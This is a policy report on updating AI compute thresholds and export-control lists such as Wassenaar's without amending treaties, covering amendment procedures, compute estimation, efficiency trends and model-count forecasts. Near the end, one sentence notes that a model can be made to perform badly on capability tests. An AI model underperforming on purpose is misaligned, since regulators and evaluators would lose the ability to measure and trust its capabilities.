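# Updating Compute Thresholds and Controlled-Technology Lists Without Treaty Amendment

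## Technical triggers and the ways to change them

Laws and treaties on dangerous technology often apply only above a numerical threshold or only to listed items. A *technical trigger* is a number, formula or list entry that determines whether a legal rule applies to an item or activity. Technology tends to change faster than legislators and diplomats can act, so many regimes let a smaller body or a simpler procedure change the trigger without changing the rest of the text. These procedures differ widely in speed and in who can block them.

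Some triggers are single thresholds. The EU AI Act places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps). Others are parameter lists, which describe many items by their technical performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, keeps lists of this kind. It coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Still others are substance lists, which identify dangerous substances by name, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules of toxic chemicals and their precursors.

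### Why rules use numbers and lists

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the state's building code, which limits the rise of each stair step to 7.5 inches. A builder can check this on the drawings, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. A rule that stairs be "reasonably safe" would require a separate judgment for each house.

Training compute has some of the same appeal. Developers estimate it when they plan a training run, so they can know beforehand which rules they will face. Outsiders could check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies already bill. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, contrasts compute with tests of what a model can do, which cost more, follow no common standard and are reliable only once the model exists. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*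 (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

A compute threshold is also only a proxy for the underlying concern, which is what a model can do. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold can't stand for decades.

A proxy for risk can be too broad, imposing duties on people who pose little danger. It can become too broad even if the rule stays the same. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the time *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared, so a threshold fixed at that level would have come to cover far more models.

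A technical trigger can also catch too little. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) recount in *Updating the CWC* that the Novichok nerve agents were absent from the chemical schedules when the convention opened for signature in 1993, though the general ban on chemical weapons still covered their use. An AI rule may miss models because of what it counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts training and that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. Yet a developer can reach frontier ability below a training threshold, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model or using more compute at inference. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these models, along with many harmless ones. It would be cleaner to count something else as well, but a body that can change only the number cannot do that.

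### Why ordinary treaty amendment is slow

An *amendment* is a formal change to a treaty's text. According to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, it requires the same formalities as making the treaty, and the consent of every party if the treaty has no amendment rule of its own. In practice, a state proposes a change, the parties negotiate, and a conference adopts a text. Each government must then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, and the change usually takes effect only when a fixed share of the parties, commonly two-thirds, have ratified. If the treaty does not specify how to calculate that share, the UN Secretary-General bases it on the number of parties at the time of acceptance, so new members can increase the number of ratifications needed.

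Even then, under Article 40 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, and the other parties keep their old obligations. A state that joins the treaty later normally follows the new text towards parties that accepted the amendment and the old text towards those that did not.

The United Nations' 2003 handbook on the final clauses of treaties describes a 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that raised the number of experts on the convention's supervising committee from ten to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002. Formally, it bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had ten members for some countries and eighteen for others. The parties agreed to treat the change as binding on all. They would probably be much less willing to do this for a weapons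 limit.

Amending the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took about 17 years. Several parties called for an amendment in 1999, and expert meetings followed, according to Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. On 5 July 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated proposals from Austria and 24 co-sponsors, as the IAEA's *Final Act* (2005) records. A conference adopted the amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, but it could not enter into force until two-thirds of the parties had joined. Nicaragua became the 102nd state to adhere on 8 April 2016, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May, with 50 of the 152 parties still outside it (World Nuclear News, *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, 2016). The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear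 Material* now lists 136 parties to the amendment.

The amendment took about seventeen years to go from the first calls for it to legal force, even though nobody at the conference opposed it. It extended the convention to nuclear facilities and to material inside each country, which is more for a parliament to approve than a new number. But changing a number in a treaty's main text would normally require the same process.

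### Annexes, opt-outs and vetoes

Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that incorporated the changes and made acceptance the default for amendments to most of its technical parts. Such an amendment now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization.

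This comparison is about as clean as the field offers, because the organisation and the subject stayed the same. The IMO's founding convention still requires express acceptance by two-thirds of the members. Amendments adopted in November 1991 entered into force in December 2008, according to United Nations treaty records. Another set, adopted in December 2021, had 11 of the 117 acceptances it needed when PortNews reported on it, apparently in early 2025. Those amendments concern the IMO's structure, including seats on its council, so politics may explain part of the delay.

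The technical part of a treaty, its *annex* or *schedule*, often has its own, easier amendment procedure. SOLAS uses an *opt-out* procedure, also called tacit acceptance, in which a change binds every party that does not object before a deadline. Under an *opt-in* procedure, a change binds only the parties that expressly accept it. Some treaties combine the two. Under the 1999 convention against terrorist financing, a proposed addition to the annex is adopted unless a third of the parties object within 180 days, but it binds only the parties that then ratify it.

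The effect of an objection varies by treaty. For most kinds of annex change under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a party that objects in writing within six months is exempt, and the change takes effect for everyone else. Under SOLAS, a change fails for everyone if enough parties object. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, a single objection within three months from any country applying the regulation in question blocked the proposal. That is close to a *consensus rule*, under which any member can veto a change by objecting.

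States also limit what simplified procedures can change. Kyoto's opt-out procedure does not apply to Annex A, which lists the greenhouse gases, or to Annex B, which contains national emission targets, and nobody can change a country's target without its written consent. Governments have long disagreed about how widely to use simplified procedures. In comments to the United Nations in the early 1980s, one government wanted them to remain an exception, for technical annexes only, while the Netherlands thought that states would increasingly accept treaties only if they could adapt them to changing circumstances.

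### Questions to ask of any procedure

Six questions bring out most of what matters in a procedure:

- Who may propose a change?
- Who assesses the proposal, and against what criteria?
- Who decides, and by what majority?
- Can a state refuse, and if so, does it exempt only itself or stop the change for everyone?
- When does the change take effect?
- Must national law follow before companies and laboratories have to obey?

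The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has unusually full answers to the first five questions. It distinguishes "amendments" from "changes" to certain technical parts. An amendment needs a conference vote with none against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour. Any party may propose a change. The head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to evaluate its consequences, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to examine whether the matter is technical and make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change enters into force for all parties 180 days after they are notified of its approval. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference, but no state can exempt itself from an adopted change.

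On those deadlines, an uncontested change would bind everyone in a little over a year. The procedure is untested because the treaty has never entered into force. It also leaves the sixth question open, since it sets when a change binds governments but not when national rules will change to match.

### Six families of procedure

In a *consensus review*, a group's members regularly go through a common list and change only what none of them opposes. Export control regimes typically work this way. Supplier states agree on common lists, usually without a binding treaty, and apply them through national law. The group's decisions have no direct effect on an exporter until a government acts on them.

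*Annex change with opt-out* is used in formal treaties. The parties adopt a change to the technical part by consensus or a large majority, and it binds every party that does not opt out. A government that takes no action therefore accepts the change, whereas under ordinary amendment its inaction would delay it.

Under some treaties, an *expert committee* of scientists assesses a candidate for listing against written criteria and recommends whether to list it. The decision then goes to a *vote of the parties*, meaning the member states or a commission of them. The experts influence which candidates reach the vote and the evidence states use to decide.

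*Executive rulemaking under a statute* happens inside one legal system, so no foreign government has a veto. A legislature writes the rule and authorises an agency to change the figure. In the US, an agency can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. In the EU, the Commission can use a delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council may object.

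In *reinterpretation of an unchanged text*, governments keep the wording but change how they interpret it. For treaties, the basis is Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which requires interpreters to consider the parties' later agreements about meaning and later practice that establishes such agreement. Reinterpretation requires no ratification, but a vague word leaves far more room for it than a figure does.

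The remaining family is the *self-adjusting formula*, in which drafters specify a method of calculation instead of a fixed number, much as some tax bands follow inflation. One proposal would state AI thresholds in "effective compute", adjusted for progress in algorithms since a base year. Each update would no longer need a vote, but parties would instead dispute the measurement, and there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

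### Tightening and loosening

A trigger may need to move in either direction. A compute threshold might have to fall as algorithms improve, or rise once models of a given size have proved safe. There are reasons to use different procedures for the two kinds of change, but they do not all support the same arrangement.

The usual argument for making tightening easier is that missed dangers can cause irreversible harm, whereas a needless control wastes money and time only until someone lifts it. This argument is stronger when a trigger requires only a report than when it imposes a ban, because an unnecessary report is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary ban. Companies covered by an outdated limit also know it and complain, while a danger missing from the list may go unreported until somebody is hurt.

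The need for consent, however, is a reason to make tightening harder, because it places new duties on states that agreed only to the old ones. Governments therefore want an opt-out or a veto over it. A pure consensus rule makes tightening and loosening equally hard. In COCOM, the Cold War export-control group that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement, any member could veto adding a technology to the lists or relaxing a control, so an outdated entry could survive whether it was too strict or too lenient.

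A formula could tighten or relax requirements without a vote. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows the idea from bank capital rules and proposes requirements on AI developers that would tighten while capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods. It argues that fixed thresholds invite strategic behaviour around the line, and that developers would find it harder to time releases around moving ones. But moving thresholds are also less predictable, so a developer planning a training run months ahead might not know whether the run will fall above or below the threshold.

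## How a compute threshold goes out of date

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. A fixed threshold goes out of date because reaching a given capability takes less compute over time and because leading developers keep using more compute.

### Estimating training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe two methods of estimation. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

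Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is usually 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The parameter method requires no information about the chips:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only these active parameters count.

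Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Multiplying that figure by six gives 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the study's total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of handling long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 6 to 7% higher. The hardware method provides a rough check. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the usual two to four months for a large training run.

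For 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods gave figures that differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is small compared with the tenfold step from 10^25 to 10^26, but it could matter to a developer close to the threshold. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures and would use their geometric mean.

Deciding which operations to count can make a much larger difference. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so a rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, because the moves were useful mainly to the model that generated them. They would exclude computation used for failed experiments, and for generating synthetic data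 (material one model writes to train others) if other developers could reuse it. However, a recital of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that contribute to a model's total.

### Why the threshold must both rise and fall

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, according to the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. At four to five times a year, compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a threshold meant to cover only frontier models must rise about tenfold every year and a half.

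A threshold meant to track a fixed capability must fall as better algorithms and data make training more efficient, but the rate of improvement is hard to measure. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* cited estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In August 2026, Barnett's *The Closing Window* cited a range of 3 to 60. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, made a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

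The table applies these rates to a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

| What the threshold follows | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier, growing 5× a year | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| A fixed capability, with efficiency improving 2× a year | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| A fixed capability, with efficiency improving 10× a year | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
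| A fixed capability, with efficiency improving 50× a year | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^19 |

A compute threshold would have to rise to keep covering the same number of models, but fall to keep covering the same capabilities. On Ho's best guess, thresholds set for these two purposes would differ by a factor of 125,000 after three years, so no single number can serve both. A threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP serves neither, since it covers more models every year while the models just below it become more capable.

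The falling threshold would soon be unmanageable. With a tenfold efficiency gain, it would reach 10^23 FLOP after two years. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above that level. Barnett adds that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model, lowering the threshold further would achieve nothing.

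The highest estimate, a roughly 60-fold fall in required compute per year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identifies the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. It calculates how fast the compute fell at each level, then averages those rates using subjective weights. A regulator needs this kind of rate to keep a known capability covered, because it shows how quickly others can reproduce that capability with less compute. But the rate for each level rests on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses direct comparisons, gives an example that a careless analyst could read as a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, times per year.

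Researchers also disagree about the cause of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain to a few innovations that help more as compute increases. Ho reports that in its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the largest experiments used only about 10^18. If the pattern holds, small developers benefit less than the headline rates imply, and a threshold that tracks capability could fall more slowly as it reached smaller scales. Ho thinks better data also explains a large part of the gain. He points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale.

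### How many models a fixed threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that meet at least one criterion, such as a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users. The paper bases its projection on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the latest entries were probably incomplete.

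They started from the total compute used for AI and projected median growth of 4.1 times a year. This figure combines two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a weighting they call subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They made assumptions about the largest run's share of this training compute and divided the compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for 90% of training compute.

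The median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. The number of models added each year was also forecast to rise.

Kumar and Manning also tested a *frontier-connected threshold*, which is set relative to the largest training run so far. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of that run, the median count would stay between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The count is stable partly because they assume that compute will remain distributed around the largest run much as it was before. Epoch AI relaxed that assumption in its May 2025 forecast, where scenarios for 2030 ranged from 3 to 56 notable models that close to the frontier, with 11 in the middle case. A frontier-connected threshold would keep the number of covered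 models manageable only if few companies could afford to train models near the frontier.

Epoch AI's middle forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. It therefore put Kumar and Manning's figure roughly a year earlier than they did. Erben and colleagues were much less certain about the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. Their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

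Epoch AI's latest count lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25, plus 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the count is close to Kumar and Manning's starting point of roughly 30 and can't yet be used to test their forecast. It does show that outsiders know little about how much compute these models used. Only 9 of the 33 entries have a high-precision estimate, and Epoch AI marks 10 as speculative. Its estimates based on test scores were off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against models with known totals.

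Neither the forecasts nor the count shows how many models a particular law covers. Kumar and Manning note that some models are available only in China, so EU and US rules don't cover them. But a law might also cover companies that modify someone else's model, which would raise the total.

### Capability that training compute misses

A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, so some of its ability comes from compute spent when someone uses it. For this reason, Epoch AI did not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. But he adds that dangerous amounts of reasoning might still require clusters large enough for governments to monitor.

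A separate threshold for inference would also go out of date. As *Beyond Training* points out, efficiency gains reduce the compute that a highly capable model uses at inference, so developers could run such a model and stay under a limit based on today's figures.

*Post-training*, the further training that follows a model's main run on a large body of data, can add a lot of capability with little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 405B on example answers, one stage of its post-training, used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the main run. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training for reasoning, and the improvement was disproportionately large. In one experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. But small models still seem less flexible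 across subjects, so a large main run remains important for general ability.

*Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Erben and colleagues propose an accounting method under which the smaller model's total could include the compute the larger model used to produce training signals, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A developer could therefore train a model far above the threshold, then distill it into a nearly as capable model that falls far below the threshold.

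If every developer needed half as much compute each year, a regulator could halve the threshold annually. But when one model gains most of its ability from its main training run and another from distillation or longer reasoning, the two can have very different capabilities at the same total compute.

### Regular review

Erben and colleagues recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they judged that 10^25 FLOP would capture too many models, including older ones unlikely to pose systemic risks, and advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26. They suggested reviewing it twice a year, taking into account the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and new evidence on efficiency. They also leaned towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond to a breakthrough between scheduled reviews.

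A threshold has to last until the next review. If reviews are six months apart, the study would allow for frontier compute to double between them. It would not normally lower the threshold when a capability spread to smaller models, because a lower threshold would also cover many old systems. Regulators would instead use other powers against particular models of concern.

The study identifies two developments that could defeat this approach. In one, developers stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. Capability then rises while total compute hardly changes, so a threshold low enough to cover the improved models would also cover many others. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, but Ho's observation about the past year suggests it may be happening.

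If efficiency improves faster than training compute grows, the threshold has to come down. Regulators might then need a further condition, such as a development date, to exclude older models. The study assumed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but noted that the measurements were poor. That assumption now looks doubtful, because Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, twice Epoch AI's figure for compute growth. However, his interval is wide enough to include the possibility that compute is growing faster.

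### Automatic formulas

A law could avoid repeated decisions by raising the threshold on a schedule, for example tenfold every 18 months. Developers would know the figure years ahead, but the schedule would work only if training compute kept growing at the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year and will reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. If nothing replaced that contribution, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI also expects the top developers' growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a larger share of the world's compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. On a fixed schedule, the threshold could eventually exceed the compute used to train the largest existing model, and the law would then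 cover no models.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would adjust to a slowdown, but whoever applies it has to know the size of that run. As of about mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would have followed within a year. It is hard to tell from public information whether growth paused or developers did not disclose their larger runs. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if growth paused, and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it continued at the fivefold rate without disclosure.

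If the largest run is secret, the threshold stays too low and covers more models than intended. That may be the safer error, but it places duties on smaller developers because a larger one has not disclosed its run. Conversely, a leading company could raise the threshold by announcing an enormous run, which would exempt its own smaller models and those of its competitors. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure and suggest that a threshold based on a trend across several frontier models would be more robust than one based on a single record.

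Mandatory confidential reports would give a regulator better figures, at least for companies within its jurisdiction. But the regulator would have to publish the threshold, and if the threshold were set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten to find that run's size. Basing the threshold on an average of several runs would reveal less.

A rising threshold is fairly easy for developers to plan around. Training takes roughly two to six months, and a threshold growing fivefold a year would rise about 2.2-fold in six months. A developer that starts below the threshold would stay below it, while one that starts slightly above might waste effort preparing for duties that no longer apply when the model is finished. A threshold that can fall, as one that tracks capability must, is a more serious problem because a training run that began outside the rules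 could end inside them. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds so that developers can plan around them.

A threshold that rises with the largest model also needs a rule for older models that fall below it. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of that would have covered GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. After Grok 4, the same formula would exclude GPT-4, although the model's abilities had not changed. Epoch AI avoids this in its database by defining frontier models as those in the top ten for training compute when they were released. A law could also set a model's status at release and end it only after a review.

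None of these formulas accounts for efficiency. If a threshold were set in effective compute, Ho's interval of 2 to 50 would produce figures that differ by a factor of 25 after one year.

### The dispute over compute as a first filter

In May 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserved closer scrutiny. Capability tests and other evidence would then determine what safety measures those models required. Heim and Koessler argued that compute can be estimated early, that outsiders can check it, and that a developer that uses less of it usually gets a less capable model.

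Sara Hooker published a broad criticism two months later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed to small models that outperform larger ones and to gains from better data and inference-time techniques. She also objected that neither the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations nor the 10^26 in a US executive order had a clear scientific justification, and that the rules did not explain how to count operations in newer types of model.

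Later evidence supports much of her criticism of fixed numbers. Reasoning models reached the public within months of her paper, and estimates of efficiency gains have risen since. About a year after the AI Act entered into force, the JRC study recommended raising the EU threshold tenfold and conceded that there was no clear answer to where it should be. The study's proposals for counting operations address many of the technical gaps she identified, but distillation and training that involves several models remain difficult.

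The case for using compute as a first filter has held up better. Compute still helps predict average performance across many tasks, though it is a poor guide to performance on any one of them. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, answer Hooker's point about small models by noting that the AI Act also lets regulators designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or impact. That answer is reasonable if regulators examine such models. If they look only at developers that report crossing the threshold, they can miss a capable model below it, and this becomes more likely as efficiency improves.

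Thresholds based on training cost or test scores also have weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A threshold based on training cost would need to account for falling chip prices as well as better algorithms, and regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments. Test scores are closer to the capability that concerns regulators, but a developer can deliberately make a model perform badly.

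## Annual list review by consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export control officials were revising limits on computing power long before anyone proposed a limit for AI training. Since 1996, they have done much of this work through the Wassenaar Arrangement's annual consensus review.

The Arrangement's predecessor, COCOM, had 17 members and controlled exports to communist countries until March 1994. Russia had been a target of those controls but joined the Arrangement at the start. The Arrangement had 33 founding states, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat. It now has 42 members.

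No treaty binds the members, and the Arrangement has no formal way to enforce compliance. Its Munitions List covers 22 categories of items designed for military use. Its dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, and many entries combine an item with a performance figure, such as a computer above a certain speed. Members should require a licence to export a listed item, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one.

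Changes to the common lists still need consensus, so NTI's description of the absence of a veto over list revisions as a difference from COCOM is misleading. Members did gain more freedom over their own controls. A government can decide how closely to follow the lists. It can also control items that are not on them, as many have done since 2022.

### One year's cycle

The cycle begins with national proposals, in which any member can suggest a new entry, a different number, clearer wording or a deletion. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether countries outside the group already supply the item, whether governments can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already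 covers it. Considering outside supply tends to raise performance limits, because once non-members sell a product freely, controlling it makes members lose trade and denies buyers very little.

Proposals then go to the Experts Group, which the Netherlands has chaired since January 2025. Technical and licensing specialists from the member states negotiate the text there, usually in spring and autumn sessions. Sponsors have good reason to narrow a proposal until everyone can accept it, though one that fails can return the following year. A separate General Working Group deals with policy.

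The plenary, a meeting of all the members, takes the final decision, normally in Vienna in December. It acts by consensus, with no opt-out or ratification. In 2020 all planned meetings were cancelled because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists remained in force.

The Arrangement published its new lists on 5 December 2025, the day after the plenary ended, according to the University of Liège (2025). National adoption takes longer, and dates vary by country. The US, for example, adopted some of the December 2021 decisions in August 2022, including controls on certain chip-design software. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* describes a second rule that adopted the rest. A government can also reconsider an entry after agreeing to it, as the US did with the 2013 entry on intrusion software.

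An uncontested proposal can therefore become common policy in less than a year, compared with about 17 years for the amendment to the nuclear material convention. But a proposal that misses one plenary usually has to wait for the next, and governments have no deadline for putting the agreed changes into law.

### The limit on computer performance

The dual-use list includes digital computers above a certain speed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the measure was Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit rose from the low thousands in the late 1990s to 190,000 MTOPS by about 2003.

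The limit had to rise because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Governments wanted to control machines suited to weapons design and code-breaking, not office equipment sold in any large city. If the limit had stayed fixed, exporters would soon have needed licences for standard products.

The unit itself was also a problem, and raising the number did not solve it. The MTOPS formula counted many kinds of arithmetic, including whole-number operations and calculations on short numbers. Mass-market processors scored well on it, so it did not distinguish them well from specialised scientific machines. It was also poorly suited to clusters, in which a buyer links many cheap processors to do the work of one supercomputer.

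In December 2005 members agreed to replace it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which they measure in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed to apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits count, because scientific simulation usually needs that precision.

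An ordinary processor of that period, running at 3 billion cycles per second and completing two 64-bit operations per cycle, had a peak of 6 billion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.8 billion, or 0.0018 WT. The first limit was 0.75 WT, so a computer would have needed about 417 of these processors to reach it, or about 139 vector processors of the same speed.

Members have raised the limit several times since:

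| Plenary decision | Limit (WT) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 |
| 2010 | 1.5 |
| 2011 | 3 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 12.5 |
| 2015 | 16 |
| 2017 | 29 |
| 2021 | 70 |

A modern server processor shows why these increases were necessary. With 64 cores running at 3 billion cycles per second, each completing 16 operations per cycle, a single chip scores about 0.92 WT, which would exceed the 2005 limit.

Between 2005 and 2021 the limit rose 93-fold, or about 33% a year. Members left it unchanged for five years, then raised it five times between 2010 and 2015, by a total factor of 21. The need for consensus evidently did little to prevent these increases, probably because most of them allowed companies in every member state to sell more computers.

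The unit has since become outdated again, at least for AI. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, but at most about 67 trillion on 64-bit numbers. With a weight of 0.3, the 64-bit figure gives one chip a score of about 20 WT. A manufacturer could remove most of the 64-bit circuits, and the score would fall sharply while the chip stayed just as useful for training AI. The US therefore uses another measure for AI chips, Total Processing Performance, which also counts operations on shorter numbers.

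Raising the 70 WT limit would not fix this, and neither would lowering it, since a lower limit would mostly catch scientific computers. Members would need a new unit or a new list entry. They replaced the unit by consensus in 2005, but by the time AI chips became a major concern, Russia, a member, was at war with Ukraine.

### What the 2024 and 2025 plenaries changed

The December 2024 plenary adopted new munitions controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and their components, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). It also adopted new dual-use controls on technologies for making metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Members clarified entries on directed-energy weapons, control systems for submersible vehicles, and certain coated substrates for making semiconductors.

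The EU incorporates changes from Wassenaar and the other supplier regimes into the legal text of its dual-use list. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes, entry by entry, the update that followed the 2024 plenary. Many of the changes are editorial. Officials moved technical notes, corrected cross-references and replaced "payload" with "mission equipment" in the spacecraft entries. Others altered what needs a licence. The update added ultrasonic atomisation to the controlled methods for making metal powders and introduced new figures for fast oscilloscopes and the output power of laser diodes. The computer-performance limit did not change, and the only edit to that entry was to a note about network equipment.

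The 2025 plenary made even more modest changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites, but mentions no new controls. Members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged to have no remaining military significance. These deletions also needed consensus, so the rule has not kept every outdated entry on the list.

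The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, under South Korea's chairmanship and on the Arrangement's 30th anniversary. The December 2025 lists were still current in late November, and no result of the plenary was available at the start of December.

### Additions blocked since 2022

The Arrangement's public statements describe the proposals members adopted but not the ones they rejected, so people outside the meetings cannot count the failed proposals or check who objected to each. Evidence about rejected proposals comes from what members have said elsewhere and from the items they later controlled on their own.

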